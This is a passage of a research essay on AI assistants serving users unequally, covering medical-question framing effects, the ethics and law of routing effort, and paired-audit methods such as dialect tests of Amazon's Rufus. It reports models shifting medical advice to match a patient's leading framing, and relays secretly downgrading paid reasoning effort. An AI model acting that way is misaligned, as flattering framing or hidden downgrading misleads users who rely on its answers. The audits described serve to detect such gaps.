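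The eight models included GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are newer than the models in the two rewriting studies. A model's two answers agreed 76.2% of the time when it got the same positive question twice, but 72.0% of the time when it got one positive and one negative question. The difference is far too large to be chance, and agreement fell for all eight models.

But the 76.2% agreement rate is arguably more striking. Nearly a quarter of the pairs reached different conclusions even though the question and evidence were identical. The model that classified the answers may have caused some of these disagreements, and a change from "higher" to "uncertain" also counts as a disagreement. Even so, a patient's wording mattered much less in this test than random variation between answers to the same question.

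The effect of framing grew in longer conversations. In one version, a simulated patient asks how effective a treatment is, then mentions a friend's success with it, and ends by thanking the model for recommending it, whether or not the model did. In the other, the patient begins with a worry, follows the opposite script, and ends by thanking the model for its warning. One patient could end up taking a treatment that the other avoids, although the model had the same evidence in both conversations.

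Yun and colleagues found no significant difference between plain and technical language in how much a leading question sways the model. This is mildly reassuring for people who don't know the medical terms, but it doesn't show that they get equally good answers.

Patients can't easily protect themselves by choosing better words. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) found that GPT-4o became less accurate when a prompt stated someone else's opinion assertively, and it recommends hedged language. Hedging may help when patients report what a friend thinks is wrong, but when the cancer patient's message used hedged language about a symptom ("some difficulty" swallowing, a "likely" side effect), GPT-4o was one of the four models that stopped recommending a visit.

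## When is less effort unfair or unlawful?

A doctor who spends an hour on a heart attack and five minutes on a sprained wrist treats two patients unequally, but the patient with the sprained wrist has no good reason to complain. Dominique-Jean Larrey, a surgeon in Napoleon's army, made it a rule that his teams treat the most dangerously wounded first, whatever their rank. An AI provider has the same reason to vary its effort, and a small example shows how much it would lose by giving every request equal effort.

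### A hundred requests

Suppose a provider receives 100 requests, 50 from each of two groups of users, and can escalate only 20. In each group, 10 requests are serious, like the one about the eviction notice, and 40 are minor. Escalation raises the chance of a good answer from 60% to 80% for every request. A bad answer does the user 100 points of harm if the request is serious and 5 if it is minor, so the need for escalation is 20 points for a serious request and 1 for a minor one.

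The groups have equal need, but the router underrates the second group's messages. It escalates all ten of the first group's serious requests and six of its minor ones, and only four of the second group's serious requests. Compare that with a router that measures need correctly and with a lottery:

| | Escalated, first group | Escalated, second group | Serious requests escalated | Loss prevented |
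|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 10 | 10 | 20 | 400 |
| Second group underrated | 16 | 4 | 14 | 286 |
| Lottery, on average | 10 | 10 | 4 | 96 |

The lottery treats the groups equally and is a terrible system. Even the second group does worse under it: the biased router prevents 80 points of loss for them, and the lottery only 48. An unfair importance estimate can be better than none for the very people it is unfair to. (If the router had escalated only two of their serious requests, the lottery would have been slightly better for them.)

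### What makes a division of effort fair?

Philosophers have proposed several standards, and they give different reasons for objecting to the biased router.

**Equal effort.** John Taurek defended something like the lottery in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Given a drug that could save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each, he would toss a coin to give everyone the same chance. A milder version, which more people would accept, requires the same effort for people with the same need. The biased router fails both versions because it escalates 32% of the first group's requests and 8% of the second's.

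**Equal results.** Amartya Sen's lecture *Equality of What?* (1979) pointed out that people differ in what they can do with the same resources. Someone who can't walk needs more money to get around as well as someone who can. Sen wanted people to have equal basic capabilities, which isn't quite the same as equal outcomes. For a chatbot, the nearest equivalent is answers of equal quality. On serious requests, the biased router gives the first group good answers 80% of the time and the second group 68%.

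**Greatest total benefit.** John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) repeats Jeremy Bentham's principle that everybody counts for one and nobody for more than one. A utilitarian would object to the 114 points of avoidable loss, and would care about group membership only because misreading it wastes effort. If all 100 requests had the same need, a strict utilitarian wouldn't mind one group getting every escalation.

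Derek Parfit's *Equality or Priority?* (1991) describes the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The biased router escalates six minor requests instead of requests from six people with serious problems.

**A guaranteed minimum.** Harry Frankfurt argued in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) that what matters is whether each person has enough, regardless of how much others have. If "enough" means an 80% chance of a good answer to a serious question, those six people don't have enough.

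Misreading one group's need is therefore wrong by every standard here, and a company can correct its scores without first deciding which is right. The six people bear nearly all of the harm, although the second group's overall rate of good answers falls only from 64% to 61.6%.

Medical ethicists have had the same disagreement about how to allocate organs and vaccines. In *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009), Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel concluded that no single principle was enough. They also rejected first come, first served, because it favours people who are well informed and can get to the front quickly. Giving the best model to people who know which phrases trigger it also favours the well informed.

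### When more effort doesn't help everyone equally

The standards come apart if the router is accurate but the model understands the second group's English less well. Suppose that on serious requests the second group gets good answers 35% of the time without escalation, 50% with one escalation and 60% with two. The second escalation might pay for restating the question and checking the answer. The first group still goes from 60% to 80% with one escalation, and a second adds nothing. The provider could spend its 20 escalations in either of these ways, among others:

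| | Good answers, first group | Good answers, second group | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for every serious request | 80% | 50% | 350 |
| Two for each serious request in the second group | 60% | 60% | 250 |

The standards of equal effort and greatest total benefit both favour the first option, despite its 30-point gap. The standard of equal results favours the second, which takes 20 points from one group to give the other 10. Parfit's principle of priority to the worse off favours the second option only if a gain to the worse-served users counts for more than twice as much as the same gain to the others, and the principle doesn't specify how much more such a gain should count. A guaranteed minimum of 50% permits the first option, while a minimum of 60% requires the second.

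Allocating escalations by need can favor the people the model already serves well, which is uncomfortable. The second group has just as much to lose as the first, but its need for a first escalation is 15 points rather than 20 because the model is worse at helping it. If the provider could afford only ten escalations, a rule based on need would give all of them to the first group. Hossen and colleagues' Llama models showed roughly this pattern, since the larger model improved English answers the most.

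If a second escalation did not help the second group, the only way to equalise results would be to make the first group's answers worse, which would help nobody. Parfit called this the levelling down objection, and it seems decisive against pursuing equal results regardless of the consequences.

But the provider chose the limit of 20. Ten more escalations would give the first group 80% and the second 60%, and would cost about 30 cents at the three-cent difference in LiteLLM's test. The provider also has a reason to pay, because the extra cost of serving dialect speakers comes partly from what it trained its model on. Ronald Dworkin argued in *What Is Equality?* (1981) that people with expensive tastes have no claim to extra resources. That argument applies to a user who wants every answer in Latin verse, but hardly to one who speaks a dialect, which is hardly a taste.

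### Hard cases

Many users prefer a fast answer, which is a good reason to give them one when they have chosen it. OpenAI's settings let people choose, and someone who picks Instant for a recipe has no grievance. That reason is much weaker when the company infers the preference from how people write or from what most users like. Most users may prefer speed because most questions are minor, and that is no evidence that a tenant with a fourteen-day deadline prefers it too.

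Paid plans are harder to condemn. The company states the price, subscribers cover the cost of the extra computing, and their money may help to keep the free plan going. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) allows inequalities that benefit the least advantaged, which could include giving subscribers better answers if the free plan exists only because they pay. Frankfurt's standard would also permit paid plans if the free answers were good enough, and OpenAI's factual error rates for Luna and Sol suggest that they may often be good enough.

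Someone who needs a good answer may be unable to pay for it, such as a tenant behind on rent. Medicine has a partial solution to a similar problem. Since 1986, US law has required hospitals that take part in Medicare to screen anyone who comes to the emergency department, and to stabilise them in an emergency, whether or not they can pay. The same hospitals can still charge extra for a private room. Similarly, an AI company could charge for longer reasoning on programming questions but use its stronger model for questions about eviction notices on every plan, though nothing obliges it to. The case for paid plans also depends on their being public, so it doesn't justify a router that gives weaker answers, without saying so, to people who are unlikely to cancel, as in the example from Mahmood's theory.

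If the word "urgent" gets a better model, people will add it to requests that aren't. In the example with correct scores, suppose ten people learn to describe minor requests as emergencies and the router can't tell the difference. Thirty requests then compete for 20 places, and on average nearly seven serious ones miss out. Ignoring claims of urgency would hurt honest people in real trouble, so it would be better to give more weight to details, such as a notice, a date or a fourteen-day deadline, than to adjectives. A false alarm costs about three cents, so the provider can afford to accept many of them.

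Dialect or halting English can be a good reason to change the kind of help an assistant gives, but it doesn't justify a lower estimate of the request's importance. A tenant who writes in broken English may need shorter sentences, a translated form or an interpreter's phone number, and a system that ignored the cue would help them less.

If speakers of some dialect did ask fewer serious questions, say 5 in 50 where others ask 10, marking down all their messages might make the router more accurate on average. But a tenant facing eviction would then get less effort because other speakers of the dialect more often ask about things like recipes. The tenant can't change that average, and the assistant can usually get better information for a fraction of a cent by asking what the notice says.

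### What the law covers

Discrimination law mostly protects listed traits, such as race or sex. Education and income are rarely among them, so the less educated Iranian user whom Claude 3 Opus served badly would have to base a complaint on national origin rather than education.

The law also distinguishes disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a neutral rule hurts one group more without good reason. A router that gives short messages a weaker model is a neutral rule, so any case against it would usually depend on disparate impact. As of early December 2026, the position looks roughly like this:

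| Law | Does it cover the quality of a general assistant's answers? |
|---|---|
| US health rule (Section 1557) | Rarely; it covers federally funded health services |
| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Only in federally funded programmes |
| Federal public accommodation law | Probably not |
| California's Unruh Act | Perhaps, for intentional discrimination |
| US consumer protection law | Yes, but it has no general requirement of equal quality |
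| Colorado's new AI law | Mostly not |
| EU AI Act | It has no general requirement of equal quality |
| EU equal-treatment directives | Probably, for ethnic origin and sex |

### Health care in the United States

The federal health department's rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act comes closest to addressing this problem. The current text, eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), bars health services that take the department's money from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers any technology they use to support clinical decisions, so it should include a chatbot that sorts a clinic's messages by urgency. It wouldn't normally include ChatGPT when someone at home asks about a rash.

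Since May 2025, these services have also had to make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure a protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. That duty suits older software with a field for race. A patient's dialect is part of the text they type, so a hospital could easily conclude that its chatbot has no such input. But the general ban still applies, and the rule's definition of national origin includes the "linguistic characteristics" of a national origin group.

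Other parts of the rule resemble the philosophers' standards. Communication with disabled patients must be as effective as communication with anyone else, which is close to equal results. Patients with limited English must get "meaningful access", which is more like a guaranteed minimum. When officials judge whether a patient got that access, they must give substantial weight to how important the communication was to the patient. A hospital that puts more effort into more important communication is therefore acting in line with the rule.

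A court struck down the rule's gender identity provisions in October 2025, but the department has confirmed that the rest remains in force (Federal Register, 2026).

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025, an executive order made it US policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Its main target was the regulations under Title VI, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. The Department of Justice (2025) removed disparate impact from its regulations in December. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same in June, and the health department and the Department of Education (2026) followed in July.

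HHS, the health department, still treats statistical disparities as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. A paired audit could therefore support a complaint, especially if the two messages differed only in a name. But it's unclear how officials would find intent when nobody told the model to treat names differently.

The change probably also weakens Section 1557. That rule takes its specific prohibitions on race and national origin discrimination from the department's Title VI regulations, and the July change deleted the ban in those regulations on methods with a discriminatory effect. This reading is open to dispute, because LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, describes the change as limited to Title VI. LeadingAge also says that people with disparate-impact claims now have effectively no recourse under Title VI, since the Supreme Court had already ruled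 out such private lawsuits in 2001. Other statutes, such as the Fair Housing Act, still recognise disparate-impact claims.

The Justice Department argues that Title VI itself bans only intentional discrimination, so the department's old regulations went further than the law behind them. It also objects that liability for unequal effects pushes organisations to count people by race and adjust the results, which can itself be unlawful discrimination. This objection is relevant to the second version of the 100-request case. A federally funded clinic that gave two escalations to every patient of one ethnic group would be taking a legal risk. If it gave two to every message that was hard for its model to interpret, it would help many of the same people without taking their ethnicity into account.

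Fourteen state attorneys general reject the federal view. Their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* argues that the president and his agencies can't rewrite laws passed by Congress, and that rules with an unjustified disparate impact can still be challenged under federal and state civil rights laws. The group includes California, New York and Illinois, so a national company can't safely treat the question as settled.

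### Public accommodations and consumers

Federal public accommodation law bars discrimination by race, colour, religion or national origin in places such as hotels, restaurants and theatres. In 2003, a federal court in Virginia held that AOL's chat rooms were not such a place, and a chatbot doesn't seem to be one either. California's broader Unruh Civil Rights Act covers business establishments of every kind and protects traits including primary language. But most claims under it require intentional discrimination, so it probably wouldn't cover a router that only counts words.

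Consumer law applies regardless of group membership. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, which could include selling a level of effort and supplying less. It also bans unfair practices, meaning those that cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. Hidden downgrading fits the second of these conditions well, because users don't know it is happening. It would be harder to show that a thin answer caused substantial injury.

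In 2023, the Commission used the unfairness ban against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face recognition system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, more often in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods. The Department of Justice and other agencies said in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that existing laws apply to automated systems as they do to other practices. The statutes haven't changed since, but the current administration is hostile to disparate impact claims, so a similar federal case about unequal answers is unlikely.

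### Colorado and California

Colorado passed the first broad state AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The new law, signed in May 2026, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

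The law covers technology that materially influences decisions about a person's access to things such as jobs, housing, insurance and health care. People who get an adverse decision can ask for an explanation, correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, have a human reconsider the decision. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these rights.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* excludes technology that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language, provided that nobody markets or intends it for use in such decisions and its usage policy prohibits that use. A general assistant can easily meet both conditions. The bill also exempts "customer service triage" and "administrative routing" that don't materially influence access to one of the listed services. So the law would apply if the tenant's landlord had used AI to choose between applicants for the flat, but it wouldn't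 apply to the poor answer about the eviction notice.

The case of a health insurer's chatbot is less clear. Sending some customers' questions to a weaker model resembles customer service triage, but a bad answer could cause someone to lose their cover. The attorney general's rules might settle such cases, but they were still in draft in October. That month, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have too little time to comply. The draft came with a statement that enforcement would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations".

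California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day but have very different thresholds (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). They also concern decisions about people, so they are a poor fit for cases where an assistant gives someone a thin answer.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and its list includes AI for triaging emergency patients. Providers of these systems must check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. A general assistant isn't on the list unless its provider intends it for one of the listed uses. Providers of most chatbots must make sure people are told that they are talking to a machine, but the Act doesn't require chatbots to answer everyone equally well.

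The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in July, also postponed the high-risk duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems as 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. The same amendment gives companies a broader legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

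Older European law is more relevant to the tenant's problem. The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 bans discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin in services available to the public, and a 2004 directive does the same for sex. Both cover indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. A neutral practice that puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

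A claimant would first have to show that scoring messages by length particularly disadvantages an ethnic group. This is easier to show for speakers of a dialect tied to one ethnicity than for people who use bare grammar in general. Once the claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the company must prove that there was none. Saving money on easy questions is probably a legitimate aim, but the company would struggle to show that scoring by length was *necessary* if another method cost about the same and treated groups more equally. No court seems to have applied either directive to the quality of a chatbot's answers.

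## How can outsiders test for unequal service?

To bring a claim under Europe's equal-treatment directives, a user would first need facts that suggest discrimination, and the company holds most of the records. But an outsider can run a paired audit, sending a chatbot the same request twice with one thing changed, and repeat it as often as time and money allow. Making sure that nothing else changes takes some care.

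### From a question to a test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant serves tenants who write halting English as well as it serves other tenants. The auditor starts by collecting questions that tenants really ask, about notices, deposits and broken boilers. Harvey and colleagues advise against reusing old text such as tweets, because it has little to do with what people ask a chatbot. The questions must also be hard enough that a careless attempt could get them wrong, because easy ones, such as what number to call for an ambulance, would get equally good answers even if the assistant's effort was unequal.

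The auditor then writes two versions of each question, both containing the same facts. The tenant's two messages don't quite meet this requirement, because the formal one mentions a "notice" and the casual one a "paper", which could be a handwritten threat. A vaguer answer to the casual message might just reflect vaguer facts. Someone other than the writer should read both versions and list the facts in each to check that they match.

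Faults in test prompts are easy to miss. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, set out a protocol for testing how models treat social groups in Iraq. When they independently reviewed their first 25 groups of prompts, one found something to correct in 24 groups and the other accepted four groups. Five supposed translations into Iraqi dialect were empty placeholders. Three prompts named what the test was measuring, for example by asking for "the same depth and style", which shows the model how to pass.

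Testers send each version to the assistant several times, because a model can give a good answer on one try and a thin one on the next. The differences between answers to identical messages show how much variation to expect by chance. Under the Iraqi protocol, testers run each prompt three times, repeat the whole test, and count a result only if it appears both times.

The auditor writes the marking scheme before reading any answers. Its criteria might include whether the answer explains how long the tenant really has and names somewhere that gives free legal help. The graders shouldn't know which version of the question each answer responds to, so the auditor may need to delete greetings such as Gemini's "Namaste".

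Then comes the comparison. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the formal message got a good answer, *c* is the number in which only the casual one did, and *n* is the total number of pairs, then

gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n*

Pairs with two good answers or two bad ones don't favour either version. If the wording makes no difference, each of the other pairs is equally likely to favour either version, and McNemar's test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one between *b* and *c*. The auditor should also decide in advance which comparisons count. Testing five dialects on four measures gives 20 chances of a false alarm, and at the 5% level we'd expect one.

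### Amazon's Rufus

Harvey and colleagues tested a real product, Amazon's Rufus, in this way. They took 30 questions that Amazon had suggested to users or reported shoppers asking, and used a program called Multi-VALUE to convert each one into five dialects. They then made four versions of each question in standard English and in each dialect: as written, in lower case, in lower case without punctuation, and in lower case without punctuation and with typos. This produced 30 × 6 × 4 = 720 prompts.

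They entered all 720 prompts into Rufus by hand in Amazon's phone app, using a new account and clearing the chat history each time. Rufus kept giving the same answer to the same prompt, so they didn't repeat any. They counted an answer as unsure if Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked some information. They counted it as incorrect if it was false or, for a question about a particular product, if it didn't point to the relevant text on the product's page. One typo turned "OLED TVs" into "Olde TVs", and Rufus said these were known for their vintage look.

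| Dialect, compared with standard English | More unsure answers? | More incorrect answers? |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | No clear difference | Yes |
| Indian English | Yes | Yes |
| Singaporean English | Yes | Yes |
| Appalachian English | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Chicano English | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The result for Chicano English means little, because the program left many of the "Chicano" prompts identical to the standard ones. With Appalachian English, the program sometimes made so many changes that the researchers discarded the prompt and generated another.

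Much of the trouble came from leaving out the verb "to be". When a question about a product contained a form of the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108. When the verb was missing, as it often is in African American and Singaporean English, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering 25 times out of 36 (69%). That percentage is rough, because the 36 prompts probably come from only nine wordings, each in four copies. But the gap is very large, and Amazon could presumably fix it. The missing verb can't explain everything, since the Indian English prompts also got more incorrect answers and speakers of Indian English don't usually drop the verb.

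The researchers could see what Rufus did but not why. Rufus combines a language model with product search and Amazon's own data, and any of these could be at fault. "This jacket machine washable" looks like something a person would type into a search box, so it seems likelier that Rufus misread the question than that it made little effort, but its visible responses aren't enough to confirm this.

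One way around this is to build a copy of the chatbot and change its parts one at a time. Harvey and colleagues built a copy of Rufus from GPT-4o-mini and a set of instructions that someone online claimed to have extracted from Rufus. The copy had no product data, so they could check only whether its answers were unsure. It matched Rufus on this more than 90% of the time and also did worse on the dialects. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because two chatbots that each gave unsure answers 5% of the time would also match about 90% of the time, even if there were no relation between the questions that drew those answers.

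### Dialect that nobody speaks

Multi-VALUE works from a linguistic atlas that records how common each grammatical feature is in each dialect. It inserts an obligatory feature every time, a moderately common one 60% of the time and a rare one 30% of the time. Its developers asked native speakers to mark any changes that looked ungrammatical, and according to *Multi-VALUE* (2022), every rule they tested scored above 81%. (Singaporean English wasn't among the dialects that speakers checked.)

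But a grammatical sentence can still be one that nobody would write. *VALUE* (2022), which describes the tool's forerunner, acknowledges that speakers choose which features to use and when. Grammar rules also miss vocabulary. When Lin and colleagues had people rewrite problems in African American English, "encode the answer" became "wrap it up", which no rule about verbs would produce. This may partly explain why their rule-generated dialect lowered scores less than the human rewrites did.

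Counting dialect features is a poor way to check whether synthetic dialect is realistic. In *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery*, Han (2026) used rules to convert Korean sentences into regional dialects, trained models on them, and scored how dialectal the models' writing was by counting known dialect words. On one set of words, a model trained with the full rules achieved 92% of the improvement that real dialect data gave. When Han removed those words from the rules and trained again, the figure fell to 8%, although other measures of the model's ability hardly changed. This suggests that the first score mostly reflected the overlap between the words in the rules and the words being counted.

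Human rewriters can also change more than the dialect. Harvey and colleagues examined a collection of tweets in African American English that paid workers had put into standard English. The workers were told to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and many also cut swear words they were supposed to keep. In more than 10% of pairs, the original contained more swearing than the standard English version. A model that reacted badly to the original could therefore be reacting to the swearing rather than the dialect.

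A third version of each question, in standard language with errors added, can help show whether a model is reacting to dialect or just to text that looks wrong. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) compared dialect with standard German in which a program had corrupted about half of the words. On every trait except friendliness, the models showed more bias against the dialect than against the corrupted text, so they weren't reacting only to errors.

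### The wrong cue, the wrong grader, the wrong day

As the persona studies showed, a different cue for the same group can reverse an audit's result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues measured how often this happens across three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of the nine combinations, at least two cues for the same race pointed clearly in opposite directions. An auditor using only one cue would have contradicted the result from most cues about a third of the time.

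Stated identity is also far more obvious than anything most users reveal. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time when the prompt stated their race, but less than 10% of the time from dialect. Dialect can still affect answers when a model fails to recognise it. OLMo 2, a small open model, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed those of the other two models. *It's How You Ask* (2026) similarly found that a writing style associated with women or men affected answers more than a woman's or man's name at the end of the message. An auditor interested in the tenant should therefore test prompts written the way the tenant writes, rather than prompts that state where the tenant comes from.

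The form of the question also affects the results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes an experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran on hiring, lending and medical triage, in which applications differed only by name. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them made about as much difference as the names did.

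AI graders have biases of their own. Jadhav (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, gave AI graders student work with the same content in different styles. The graders took roughly a point off essays with non-native phrasing, despite instructions to ignore style, but hardly penalised it in mathematics or programming. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models, which score answers during a model's training, matched human preferences 4% less accurately on texts in African American English. Using a grader from another company is not enough to avoid the problem, since *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports negative associations with the dialect in at least nine of ten models from several parts of the world.

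Graders in an audit mark the assistant's answer, which is usually in standard English whatever the user wrote. The auditor can therefore keep out most of this bias by showing the grader the same standard version of the question with both answers. Human graders are an alternative, but they are slow. Alseelawi and Aljumaily budget about 576 hours of marking for a test of 12 systems.

Testing with new accounts gives a clean comparison, but it can't show how an assistant uses the history in a real tenant's account, which may include months of conversations about money trouble. Tonneau and colleagues imitated stored memories by putting a line such as "User name is Tyrone" before the question. They also caution that the version of a model that programmers access may behave differently from the consumer app, which can have extra instructions and filters.

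Models also change from week to week. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on the same type of puzzle on four dates in October and November. At low effort, its accuracy ranged from 71% to 87%. An auditor who sent all the formal messages on the best date and all the casual ones on the worst could have found a 16-point gap unrelated to wording. Sending both versions of each message within minutes of each other, in random order, mostly removes this risk.

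### How many pairs?

The number of pairs an auditor needs depends mainly on the smallest gap that matters. An audit that can't detect a 2-point gap could miss a fault like the router score that was 0.3 too low for one group, because that fault caused an average gap of only 1.9 points.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, which also works for two versions of a question. When the gap is small it comes to

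*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p* ÷ *g*²

where *p* is the share of pairs that disagree (one good answer and one bad) and *g* is the gap. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that is really there. For a 2-point gap with 20% of pairs disagreeing,

*n* ≈ 7.85 × 0.20 ÷ 0.02² ≈ 3,900

In an audit of that size, 780 pairs would disagree. A 2-point gap would split them about 429 to 351, and with fewer pairs, a split that uneven could easily be due to chance. Entering 7,800 messages in a phone app at two minutes each would take 260 hours.

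Here is the smallest gap that audits of different sizes would detect 80% of the time:

| Pairs | If 20% of pairs disagree | If 5% of pairs disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 points | Not achievable |
| 279 | 7.5 points | 3.8 points |
| 1,000 | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 3,900 | 2.0 points | 1.0 point |
| 15,700 | 1.0 point | 0.5 points |

In the top right-hand case, only about five pairs would disagree. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out that an exact test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. The Rufus audit had 30 questions per dialect with typos, so by that standard a gap of less than 20 points couldn't have been significant. Koul's router test, with 279 questions, was too small to detect the losses expected from its accuracy figures.

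Real tests seem to fall within the table's range. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), between 5% and 20% of pairs disagreed. But the paper tested for many possible biases at once, which required a stricter threshold, so even with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs it could reliably detect only gaps of at least 4 or 5 points.

The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Ten rewrites of one eviction question aren't worth ten different questions. A standard correction multiplies the number of pairs by

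1 + (*m* − 1) × *k*

where *m* is the number of pairs per question and *k* is how strongly their results correlate. With ten pairs per question and the correlation of 0.3 that Alseelawi and Aljumaily assume, the 3,900 becomes about 14,400. Auditors can also go wrong with ready-made calculators. Kotawala shows that a natural way of adapting three common tools to paired data gives half the right number, such as 515 pairs instead of 1,028.

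Repeating each question helps when much of the noise comes from the model. In a worked example in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), asking every question ten times instead of once reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 13.2 points to 7.5. But repeating questions can't make up for having too few of them.

An audit that finds no gap hasn't shown that none exists. To show that a gap is smaller than 2 points, the auditor needs an estimate whose whole margin of error lies between −2 and +2. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number of pairs this requires, which comes to about 3,100 when 20% disagree. That seems too low, because the margin of error can cross either limit. If the true gap were zero, an audit of that size would succeed only about 60% of the time, and an 80% chance would require about 4,300 pairs.

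### Checking effort from outside

Besides the quality of answers, an auditor can measure how long each answer took, how long it is and, with some services, how many reasoning tokens the company reports. All three are poor measures of effort. A busy server causes delay, and a long answer can be padding. Zhang and colleagues found that a middleman can alter a token count or add a pause.

They ignored all three in their own method. They wanted to check relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A relay that charges a flat monthly fee can save money by quietly switching a customer's request from high effort to low, and one that charges by the token can earn more by switching it from low to high.

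To test a relay, the auditor sends it the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the high effort the customer has paid for and once at low effort. One type of puzzle asks for a winning move in Nim, a game of taking stones from heaps, at a difficulty where low effort starts to fail and high effort still succeeds. The high-effort answer should be consistently better if the relay applies the effort requested, but if it secretly uses low effort for both requests, either answer is equally likely to be better.

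The auditor keeps score like a gambler who starts with $1 and stakes a fraction *f* of the current total on the high-effort answer in every pair. A win multiplies the total by 1 + *f*, a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*, and a tie changes nothing. Since nobody knows the best *f* in advance, the method averages over all of them:

*E* = average, for *f* from 0 to 1, of (1 + *f*)ʷ × (1 − *f*)ˡ

where *w* is the number of wins and *l* the number of losses. If the relay is cheating, the game is fair, and the chance that *E* ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and stop as soon as it does. Seven straight wins give *E* ≈ 32, which is enough. With one loss, it takes ten wins.

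In a controlled test, this method certified every honest service and only 3.7% of those that had secretly lowered the effort. Adding a delay didn't help the dishonest services pass. Zhang and colleagues also tested seven commercial relays, and six failed on at least one model. Of 89 tests in all, 69 ended in certification.

Some of the other 20 are weak evidence of cheating. With GPT-6.1 Sol, one relay scored 90% at high effort and 70% at low effort, and another scored 90% and 72%. The method labelled the first a downgrade and the second an upgrade, though the results are nearly identical and high effort did clearly better in both. A relay fails the test if its honesty isn't confirmed within the allotted number of pairs. Other results are much stronger evidence. For example, Gemini 4 Argon scored 1% and 2% on a relay, compared with 100% and 10% on an honest connection.

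### Could the same method compare users?

An auditor could adapt a test that varies the effort setting by leaving that setting alone and changing the user instead. For example, the auditor could send an identical puzzle from two accounts, one of which has a history of messages in halting English. If the system treats both users alike, each account is equally likely to get the better answer, and the auditor can test this by betting against it. The puzzle has to stay the same because the system might misread a version rewritten in dialect.

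Zhang and colleagues assume that the relay is cheating and require evidence that it isn't. An auditor comparing users would instead assume equal treatment and look for evidence against it, so a test that found none wouldn't show that the service is fair.

It would also need far more pairs. Seven pairs can be enough for a relay because high effort sometimes solves nearly every puzzle and low effort almost none. For a 2-point gap between users, with 20% of pairs disagreeing and bets in both directions, the researchers' approximation implies an average of at least 3,700 pairs, about as many as the ordinary test needs.

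A gap between the accounts wouldn't prove unequal effort, since Claude 3 Opus gave worse answers after some biographies even when it had almost no room to reason. The auditor could repeat the comparison with effort set to high for both accounts. If the gap closed, too little effort would be the most likely cause, though extra reasoning might also help a model recover from some other mistake.

The method may not work on some of the strongest models. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test 7 of the 27 models they tried, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Even at low effort, these two models reason for longer when a problem needs it, so the effort settings seldom give different answers. Only one type of puzzle showed a difference with Claude Fable 5.2, and it cost about $1.30 a pair, so 3,700 pairs would cost about $4,800.

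Puzzles may also fail to reveal unequal service. A Nim position looks hard no matter who sends it, so a router or model might give everyone full effort on it and still underrate a tenant's casual message about an eviction notice. Testing messages like the tenant's requires graded answers, which can show that one tenant got worse help than another but not how much work went into each answer.

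## How can providers find gaps in their own records?

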